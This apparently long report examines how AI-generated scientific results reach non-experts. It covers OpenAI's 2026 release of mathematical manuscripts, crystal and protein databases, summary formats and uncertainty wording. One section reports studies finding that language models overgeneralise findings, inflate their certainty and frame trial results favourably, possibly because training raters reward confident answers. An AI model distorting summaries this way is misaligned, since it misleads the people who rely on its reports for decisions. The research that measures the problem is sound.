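A language model can judge which results will interest readers because it learns from people writing about what interests and bores them. It therefore models readers' knowledge and general tastes. But those tastes are a blend of many writers' tastes, so the judge can't account for what is at stake for a particular farmer unless someone supplies that information. OpenConjecture, a dataset described by dlscience, already applies a similar method to research mathematics. It collects conjectures from recent papers and uses GPT-5-mini to score how interesting they are.

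A developer who wanted a science-only solver would have to keep such a judge in a separate system. If the judge scores only questions, before anyone has tried to answer them, it cannot favour answers that look convincing. Scoring finished results by how impressive they look will tend to let persuasive mistakes through, and the independent audit then loses some of its value, even though the solver itself still has no information about people.

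### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, by far its largest collection of machine-made mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and released the results it judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

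OpenAI said it was releasing the results to advance human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics. It said it had posed so many problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests and it needed harder ones. The problems therefore had to be good tests of a model, whether or not anyone was waiting for the answers.

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that some might contain errors. It withdrew three of them a day after release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s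 AI solving problems*. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so readers can see what changed.

For some results, OpenAI supplied formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with such proofs at the time of release, or 34 per cent of 372. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, put the share at about 42 per cent of main results by late November. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain the increase, though the two counts may not cover quite the same thing. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, noted that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no formal proofs.

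Legibility varied even for mathematicians. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. These are impressions of a few papers out of hundreds, so they are not a reliable guide to how legible the papers were on average. But the colleague's experience shows that a result can pass a filter for significance and still be illegible to one of the people most likely to care about it.

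The number and length of the papers are also an obstacle. Many run to more than 100 pages, and a referee who finished one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to read all 722. Mathematicians had to decide for themselves which of the papers OpenAI had selected for publication they should read first.

### The advisory group's recommendations

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published advice on how laboratories should handle such results. The group consists of nine mathematicians and is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), one of the nine, writes that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from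 confidentiality requirements.

In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, AGMAI first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The rest of its advice is for laboratories that continue such testing. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the laboratory should search the literature for earlier sources of its ideas and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper. The laboratory should also provide a formal proof as far as possible, or say clearly what remains unchecked.

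OpenAI's previous release shows why the literature search matters. In August, the company published a result on how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. The mathematician Miller told Scientific American that the proof presented an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator as original. He called this research misconduct. Readers who cannot check the proof may still want to know whose idea it was so that they know whom to ask about it.

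AGMAI also asks laboratories to name the model, publish the prompts and a summary of its reasoning, and report the time taken and the estimated cost. A laboratory that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many problems of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. The results should go into a repository that no AI laboratory controls, and nobody should treat their release as marketing.

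OpenAI followed some of this. It published the approximate number of problems posed, an average computing cost equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and abridged reasoning for ten families. It did not name the model, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. It used its own GitHub repository but said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group regarded publication as the start of a process, since people still need time to understand the results and connect them to existing mathematics. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help with this.

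Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for connected, curated repositories, which would be closer to a library than a bulk release, and for subject experts to guide the building of reusable collections of formal proofs. Curators would know what other mathematicians are working on, so they could supply the part of the audience model that covers what readers know.

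### The objections of the Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the release altogether. The Indian Express quotes its complaint that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The association denied that the release advances mathematics. It said that mathematicians' own idea of progress draws on history and on what matters in each field, and that publishing more than 700 files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's opening request that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on their internal models.

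The association opposed AI in mathematical research from the outset, so its verdict on the papers isn't independent evidence of their quality. But its argument about selection doesn't depend on their quality, because even if every proof were correct, a company would still have chosen which of the field's questions to settle.

In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had also warned in an open letter that using open problems to test new models could end lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed the letter. The harm would come from how readers react to a result. A mathematician who has spent years on a problem may correctly understand that a machine has solved it and move on, and the methods she would have developed may never exist. A filter that scores results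 by the importance of the problem would make this more likely, because the most important problems tend to be the ones people are working on.

OpenAI can answer that withholding a solution leaves people working on a problem that is already solved. The advisory group seems to agree on this point, since it wants laboratories that already have significant results to release them as soon as possible.

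### Why the number of failures matters

The October release came with an approximate number of problems attempted, but the August release did not. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents a selection of ten results on open problems, each with a formal proof. It estimates that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's public prices for another of its models, Sol. It doesn't give the number of problems the model tried and failed to solve.

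Suppose each attempt costs $200 on average, whether it succeeds or fails. If the model solved ten problems out of 20, the true cost per solution is $400. If it solved ten out of 2,000, the cost is $40,000. An official deciding whether to buy such a system for a national laboratory would want to know which figure is closer to the truth, but she cannot find out by having the ten proofs checked.

When results lack formal proofs, the number of failures also affects how far to trust them. Suppose that, when a model fails to solve a problem, it produces a wrong but convincing proof one time in a hundred. If it solves 10 of 20 problems correctly, it would also produce 0.1 wrong proofs on average, so about 1 per cent of the published proofs would be wrong. If it had to try 2,000 problems to get 10 correct solutions, it would produce about 20 wrong proofs, which would make up two-thirds of those published.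 A reader who sees only the published proofs cannot tell which case applies.

Formal proofs largely protected readers of the August release from this second problem, but fewer than half of October's main results have one. At the same invented rate, the 3,600 or so unsuccessful problems in October would have put about 36 false results among the 372 families. All of them would be in the 216 or so families whose main result has no formal proof, so about one in six of those results would be wrong. The true rate may be much lower. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, although he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

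If each family counts as one solved problem, dividing 372 by the total of 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 per cent. The total does not show why the other problems are missing from the release. Some may have been solved and judged too minor to publish. The failures may also be concentrated in certain fields, so that the model solves a third of the problems in one and almost none in another. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Infobae quotes him as saying that this is how open science works.

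Outsiders can avoid the difficulty by setting the problems themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by leading mathematicians, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) credited the company with solving five. A reader who knows no mathematics can understand this score, whether or not all five proofs are sound, because someone other than the company chose the ten problems.

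### Crystals and proteins

The natural sciences have had bulk releases too, and two from DeepMind had very different receptions. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, which predicts new inorganic crystals. The project produced 2.2 million candidate structures and selected about 381,000 of them as the most stable. A crystal counts as stable here if no mixture of other known or predicted compounds made from the same atoms has a lower calculated energy. This tests whether the crystal would tend to turn into something else, but doesn't test whether a chemist could make it or would have any use for it.

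Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), both materials chemists, examined the release in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many entries were trivial variations on known compounds, and thousands would be impractical because they contained scarce radioactive elements. They thought the approach was promising but needed more expertise in crystallography and in how chemists make materials.

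Two of Cheetham and Seshadri's three tests require information that the energy calculation lacks. Novelty depends on what chemists already know, and usefulness depends on what people want from a material. Neither test requires a model of human psychology. Checking the entries against a list of known compounds and a list of rare or dangerous elements would have removed many of the ones they objected to, and a science-only AI could hold both lists. Usefulness is harder to test, because somebody would have to describe the batteries, magnets or turbine blades that people need.

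The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, run by DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, needs such a filter much less. It offers more than 200 million predicted protein structures, with almost no selection for the interesting ones. A biologist usually looks up a particular protein she already has in mind, perhaps because a mutation in it causes the disease she studies. Someone searching GNoME's crystals for a better battery has no name to look up and must sort through candidates, so a weak filter is a much bigger problem for him.

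The database also shows how far users can trust each prediction. Every position along the protein's chain has a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores below 50 mean that users should not rely on the predicted shape. A separate chart shows the estimated error in the position of one part relative to another. Two sections of a protein may each be predicted with high confidence even though the predicted angle between them is little better than a guess.

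These scores describe the prediction and don't depend on what the reader has at stake, so the machine can produce them without a model of the reader. They work because most users know how to read them. A trained biologist knows that a low score often marks a stretch of protein with no fixed shape, which can be a useful finding. A hospital manager might think the same score meant the program had failed, and she probably wouldn't know which protein to look up.

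### Whether asking the question is enough

A defender of science-only AI could reply that the trouble comes from letting machines produce results in bulk. If a person poses each question, she has already judged the answer worth having, so the solver doesn't need a way to judge which results are interesting. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal that people turn a useful task into a well-specified one before giving it to the system.

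The reply works when the person who asks is also the person who will act. When the mayor asks how likely the school is to flood, any answer is useful to her, even "the simulation cannot determine this". Nobody has to choose afterwards which answers to publish, so the problem of hidden failures doesn't arise.

It works less well for the October release. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to test the model and still had to judge which of the results were significant. People who write tests have to consider more than whether a result would be significant. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a set of open problems for AI systems and tries to ensure that any solution will be interesting, but a program must also be able to check the answers. This favours questions that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, a bias that Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges.

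People may not have posed all the October problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model may have posed these problems itself. This is unconfirmed, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about it. If the mathematicians are right, no person selected those problems in advance, and OpenAI's judgement of significance was the only check on whether they were interesting.

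The people who ask a research question may also have different interests from those who later use the answer to make a decision. One of the August results concerns the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, and OpenAI notes that it is related to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An official who buys encryption for a health service needs to know whether the result changes what she should buy, but the mathematicians who made the problem famous weren't trying to answer that. One of the October manuscripts claims a faster method of multiplying large tables of numbers, a step that takes up much of the world's computing. thezvi points out that nobody has yet found a case in which the method is faster in practice. A minister who didn't know this might conclude that data centres will soon need less electricity.

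Relying on questions also misses what nobody thought to ask about, as when the mayor asks about the school but not the road to it. A translator could catch some of these omissions with a list of the 30 or so places the town depends on, such as its main roads and drinking water pumps. A clerk could write the list in an afternoon. It would show what matters to the town without describing how anyone there thinks, but it would help only with the places the clerk remembered to include.

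## Summarising results for people outside the field

A reader outside the field usually learns about a published result from a few sentences of prose. Those sentences leave out most of the result and can mislead the reader even when each one sounds reasonable.

### One finding shortened twice

*Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* describes a small study at a single centre. Researchers showed 61 patients a radiologist's report on an MRI scan of a fistula (an abnormal channel near the anus) and a summary written by ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 31 patients to read about a simple case and 30 to read about a complex one, and none of the patients knew which text ChatGPT had written. The patients rated the AI summaries as more readable, comprehensible and useful, with an average gap in comprehensibility of 1.19 points for the simple case and 1.60 for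 the complex one. Those who read about the simple case trusted the two texts about equally.

A first short version might read, "Patients at one centre found AI summaries of fistula scans easier to understand than the original reports." This leaves out the number of patients, the size of the differences, the contrast between simple and complex cases, and the finding on trust. A hospital manager whose doctors can check only some of the summaries would miss a reason to have them start with the complex cases. If she hoped the summaries would make patients trust their reports more, she would also miss that the simple case showed no clear sign of this.

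A second shortening might read, "AI summaries help patients understand medical reports." A cancer clinic could adopt the summaries without realising that the evidence comes from 61 people reading about fistulas. The shortening also turns a finding about patients' ratings into a claim about their understanding. The patients rated the summaries as easier to understand, but people can do that and still answer questions about them incorrectly. A manager who believes the short sentence might cancel the phone calls in which nurses check that patients have understood their results.

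A one-sentence summary has room for perhaps two of these qualifications. Which two to keep depends on the decision, just as the best yes-or-no question differed between the two towns on the river.

### How language models broaden conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models drop such qualifications. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, 100 from medicine and 100 from general science journals and psychology. The other 600 covered full medical articles.

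Two coders marked a conclusion as generalised if it took any of three forms. The first is the generic, a statement about a whole category that does not specify how many of its members it covers, such as "children like sweets". The second is the present tense. For example, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers in one abstract but "is associated" with fewer cancers in DeepSeek's summary. The third is a recommendation, as when a model turns evidence for a diet into advice to consider it. As a check, a third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing which came from machines, and largely agreed with the first two.

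Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether a broad conclusion was justified. They counted how many summaries had one and compared this with the original texts. These are the percentages for the 100 medical abstracts, for the models that received both a plain request and a request for accuracy:

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
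| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across all the models and abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The Claude models were the exception, since their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

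Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they have not tested this. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's choice of words varies least, than at 0.7.

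The researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries of 100 medical articles that experts wrote for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4 and 4o, and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had used summaries by press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

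One of the articles reported on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. It controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses, and had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, although the original conclusion did not say that it was safe. A health service deciding whether to pay for years of treatment needs to know that the results cover 26 weeks, and one choosing between dulaglutide and another drug needs to know that the comparison was with a placebo.

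Peters and Chin-Yee think training may be partly to blame. The people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident answers that apply widely, so the model learns to write them. If so, this is the pressure that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, since the summaries come to suit the raters at the expense of faithfulness to the source. A science-only AI not trained on human approval would escape that pressure, but it could still pick up the habit from scientific papers, because 108 of the 200 original abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion.

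### Whether readers notice the wording

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the experiment shows only that models loosen the language of abstracts, not that they mislead readers about the size of an effect. A later experiment answers part of this objection. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate one-sentence conclusions on five-point scales, including one for how widely each conclusion applied. People rated generics as applying more widely, by about a third of a point, than the same claims in the past tense or with a hedge.

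Specialists also read generics more narrowly than laypeople do. Psychologists' ratings of how widely generics apply were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' ratings were 0.48 points lower. A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" may therefore intend a narrower claim than a minister takes from it. The experiment did not test whether this difference leads to worse decisions.

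Peters and Chin-Yee had proposed that developers make their systems automatically summarise results in the past tense. A system can follow this rule without information about its readers, and the rule seems to have little downside, because people in the 2026 experiment found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics. But the past tense narrowed the psychologists' interpretation of the claims more than the laypeople's, so the rule is less helpful for laypeople, who misread the claims more.

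Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a medium-sized effect. Of the people who answered, 64 per cent chose "this study suggests" and 6 per cent chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often explaining that non-experts would find it easiest to interpret. That explanation may not reflect what produced its choice, but a translator that relied on this assumption about lay readers would choose a wording that few of them wanted.

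### Newer models and other measures

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 experiment directly with models released in 2026. The closest study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured changes in certainty instead of scope. Five models, mostly small ones, rewrote single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average view of 129 people better than a typical member of that group did, although the members often disagreed with each other.

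When the models were asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38 to 64 per cent of cases. When they rewrote it as *New York Times* journalism, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 changed the certainty in about 75 per cent of cases. Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In medical text, Claude had made 20 per cent of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. A result that passes from a solver to a translator, an adviser and a speechwriter could go through several such rewrites.

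Some of the advice from 2025 doesn't carry over. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem, that making a model always pick its most probable next word increased the distortion, and that Claude was no longer an exception. The two studies measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a ministry setting up a translator would need to test either study's settings on its own documents before relying on them.

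Writing for laypeople does not seem to be the main cause of these errors. Four of the five models changed the certainty of radiology findings less often when simplifying them for patients than when merely paraphrasing them. Similarly, in *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarised clinical trials for three audiences, including patients, and the summaries were about equally faithful for each. The biggest problem was claims that nobody could trace to the trial record, and the models also tended to present results in a favourable light. A checker can find such errors by comparing the summary with its source, without knowing the intended audience.

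*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion.

These findings about AI are themselves easy to overgeneralise. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5 per cent of abstracts of AI evaluation papers draw conclusions about AI in general from the particular models tested. A summary such as "Language models exaggerate science" does the same. A hospital choosing among the models of 2025 would not learn from it that Claude stayed close to its sources and Llama 3.3 did not.

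### Kosmos and the accuracy of synthesis

A summary of a single paper can be compared with the paper, but some AI research systems also draw conclusions that no earlier text contains. Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports that combine its own data analysis with published work.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of the Kosmos system's reports. The experts supported 79.4 per cent overall. They could reproduce 85.5 per cent of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature. Synthesis statements interpret the other results, and the experts judged only 57.9 per cent of these to be reasonable.

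The percentages imply only 19 synthesis statements, of which 11 passed. With so few, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. The company also chose the three reports, which it describes as representative.

For a reader who sees only the synthesis, the interpretations may be less reliable than the 57.9 per cent figure suggests. The experts judged only whether each interpretation followed from the results behind it, which they had to assume were correct. Suppose an interpretation rests on one data analysis, fails if that analysis is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The chance that both the analysis and the interpretation are right is then 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50 per cent. If the interpretation also needs one claim from the literature, the chance falls to about 41 per cent.

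One rejected statement shows how an interpretation can hide a weak result. Kosmos compared fats in the brains of mice from a cooling experiment. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 per cent of one class of membrane fat in cooled mice, 30.0 per cent in mice kept warm and 30.6 per cent in the control group. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The expert doubted that so small a difference meant anything, particularly as the control mice fell in between. A reader given only the interpretation could not have known how small the difference was.

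Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and they report that evaluators found its claims too strong. Busy readers tend to want the synthesis because it explains what the numbers mean, so the sentences that reach a minister are likely to be the least reliable in the report.

A partial remedy that doesn't require a model of the minister is to label each sentence in a report as measured, taken from the literature or inferred. A program could do this for Kosmos reports, because Kosmos links every statement in them to code or to a publication. The translator would have to keep the labels when it shortened the report, and someone would have to tell the minister how often inferred statements turn out to be wrong.

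### Trials of plain-language summaries

A faithful summary may still fail because readers do not understand it. Plain-language summaries are meant to prevent this, but they are slow to write. *ReLay* (2026) reports that medical writers spend more than 165 minutes on each one on average, and that language models can cut the drafting time by over 40 per cent.

Several studies of AI-written summaries have measured qualities of the text or readers' opinions of it. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 human-written summaries of Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence with 18 by ChatGPT-4o. *ReLay* cites the trial as evidence that machine summaries can match or occasionally beat human ones in readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines. None of these criteria tests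 whether a reader could answer a question about the treatment afterwards.

Other experiments have tested comprehension. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), 120 Americans answered questions about Supreme Court rulings after reading either a summary by legal professionals or one by GPT-4 at the reading level of a 12-year-old. The simpler summaries helped people understand the main features of the rulings. *From complexity to clarity* describes a similar experiment with scientific papers, in which readers understood more from AI-written lay summaries than from human-written ones. In both cases, the advantage seems to come from simpler language. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that one-line machine summaries of papers can be harder to read than the abstracts, despite being shorter.

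If a comprehension test asks only what a summary said, readers can get full marks even when the summary is wrong. This is a real risk because simplicity and accuracy can conflict. *FactPICO* (2024) found that medical summaries written by GPT-4 and Llama 2 contained more invented information than the less simple ones written by Alpaca, a weaker model. A fair test must therefore take its correct answers from the original result.

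An even better test would track the decisions readers go on to make. Hasani, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, noted that no one had yet tested how AI translations affect real consultations. They planned two randomised trials in which neurosurgery patients would receive a doctor-checked translation before their appointments.

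### Drug facts boxes and summary-of-findings tables

A developer could avoid much of the trouble with prose by having the machine fill in a fixed form. The best-known example is the drug facts box, a one-page table that Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin modelled on the nutrition label. It lists what a drug is for, who should and should not take it, and what happened in trials to people who took it and people who did not. The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that its two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning or functioning. It also gives the numbers for brain swelling and bleeding.

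Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch reported randomised trials of the box in 2009. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reports that in such trials, consumers who received the box understood more and made better-informed choices than those who received the standard drug information.

Other researchers are more cautious about fact boxes. *Risk communication in tables versus text* notes that the standard information in an earlier comparison was long, hard to read and gave different facts about benefits and harms from those in the box. Readers may therefore have done better because of the box's content rather than its table format. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* notes that a guideline group found only two small trials of fact boxes it could include. Both had favourable results, but the group gave no clear recommendation.

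Medical evidence reviews use a similar device, the summary-of-findings table. It lists the main outcomes of a treatment, the risk of each with and without the treatment, and a grade for the quality of the evidence. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* describes a small trial in which readers took an average of 1.5 minutes to find the risk without treatment when the review had such a table, and 4 minutes when it did not. The important outcomes were identified by 53 per cent of readers with the table and 33 per cent without it, but in so small a trial that difference could easily arise by chance. Readers with the table were no quicker at finding how confident the reviewers were in the evidence.

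A machine can use these forms to report results without a model of its readers because the people who designed the forms have already considered what readers need. The drug facts box puts benefits beside harms on the assumption that a patient has to weigh one against the other. It uses plain numbers because its designers tested what consumers could understand. Its column for people who did not take the drug guards against a likely misreading, since an ordinary leaflet lists headaches as a side effect without showing how many people get them anyway. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* reports an experiment on this point, with drug facts boxes among the formats tested.

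Testing continues after publication. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* (Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned randomised trial comparing two versions of the summary-of-findings table among people who use Cochrane reviews. If readers find a table confusing, its designers can change it without adjusting the solver, so readers' preferences do not affect the solver.

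A form also makes omissions visible. When Llama 3.3 left out the 26 weeks and the placebo, its sentence about dulaglutide still looked complete. A table with a row for trial length and a column for the placebo group would have had blanks that even a reader with no medical training could notice.

### Where a template fails

Someone still has to decide which outcomes a summary-of-findings table reports. *Towards core outcome set (COS) development* counted the outcomes in these tables in 216 Cochrane reviews. Twenty-seven tables listed a single outcome, 32 listed seven, and two listed more. If a table on dulaglutide reported only blood sugar, a doctor who hoped the drug would also help her patients lose weight would learn nothing about that from the table, which would have no blank row to show that weight was missing.

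A template also suits only one kind of decision. The aducanumab box suits a patient deciding whether to take the drug. A minister deciding whether to fund it also needs to know how many people would be eligible, what it would cost and what else the money could fund. The trials tested the box on consumers, so they do not show how a minister would read it.

The largest gap is in subject matter. *Developing principles for sharing information about potential trial intervention benefits and harms* notes that drug facts boxes apply only to pharmaceuticals. Regulators assess new drugs every year using much the same kind of trial, so it is worthwhile to design a form and test it on readers. River floods recur often enough for a regional authority to do the same, using a table with a row for each public building and columns for the chance, depth and date of flooding. But if the simulation shows that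 the river bank behind the school is about to collapse, the table has no field for that result, and a system that only fills in the table cannot identify it as something the mayor would want to know.

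## Showing uncertainty in words, numbers and graphs

A report can keep every qualification in a result and still mislead readers by how it shows uncertainty. Suppose the river simulation gives a town a 5 per cent chance of flooding. The translator could write "very unlikely", print the number or draw a graph of possible water levels. All three would be correct, but experiments show that people form different beliefs and make different decisions depending on how the same information is presented.

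### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Steele's argument about coarse scales holds even if readers understand each word exactly as the adviser means it, though often they don't. The IPCC's 2007 report used a fixed vocabulary that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" (a probability below 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (above 99 per cent). On this scale, "likely" meant above 66 per cent and "very likely" meant above 90 per cent.

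Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to show what probability they thought the IPCC's authors meant. Some saw only the probability words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence. The table below combines the first two groups, who saw no numbers in the text.

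| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, word alone | Median reading, word with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme terms as less extreme than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent, and when the terms appeared without numbers, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Interpretations did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same word, even though some of the sentences with "unlikely" contained a second negative that could have confused people.

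The table of definitions helped only a little. When asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that "very likely" could mean, 6 per cent of the people who could open the table gave a range entirely above 90 per cent, as the IPCC defines it, compared with 3 per cent of those who had no table. Printing the range in the sentence worked better, but it still left 41 per cent of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions, down from 53 per cent.

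Errors of this size can change decisions. Town A should build its barriers if the chance of needing them exceeds 0.3. The true chance is 0.05, and the translator correctly writes "very unlikely". A council that reads this as 0.33 builds the barriers, spending 3 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5 (0.05 × 10). A council that sees the range and reads the phrase as 0.17 does not build. The riverside hospital should move its patients only if the chance of a flood exceeds 0.1, so it moves them on either reading, even though the true chance is below its threshold. Councils may not read flood warnings the way these volunteers read sentences about the climate, but the example shows that a better display can correct one reader's decision without changing another's.

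The pattern extends beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey published in 2014 by Budescu and three colleagues, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges beside the phrases brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions in every sample and made them more alike across languages.

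A translator could also keep the words but change the numerical range each one stands for. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based the ranges on how Americans ordinarily use four phrases, then tested them on Australian and British readers. According to Budescu, readers' interpretations matched the new scale about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's scale. This is a clear improvement, although most interpretations still didn't match.

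Not everyone at the IPCC saw a need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of its summaries for policymakers, as saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current descriptions and that none "raised any serious objection". But a lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone interprets words for probability as they do. A minister who reads "very likely" as 70 per cent would not object, because the sentence makes sense to her.

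Budescu recommends giving both words and numbers. Numbers alone would avoid the problem, but he notes that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words and avoid exact numbers because they can suggest false precision. He also recommends narrowing the range when the evidence allows. For example, a report might say "likely (66–85%)" in one sentence and "likely (80–90%)" in another. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, and these fell within the IPCC's definitions 39 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for readers who saw the full ranges.

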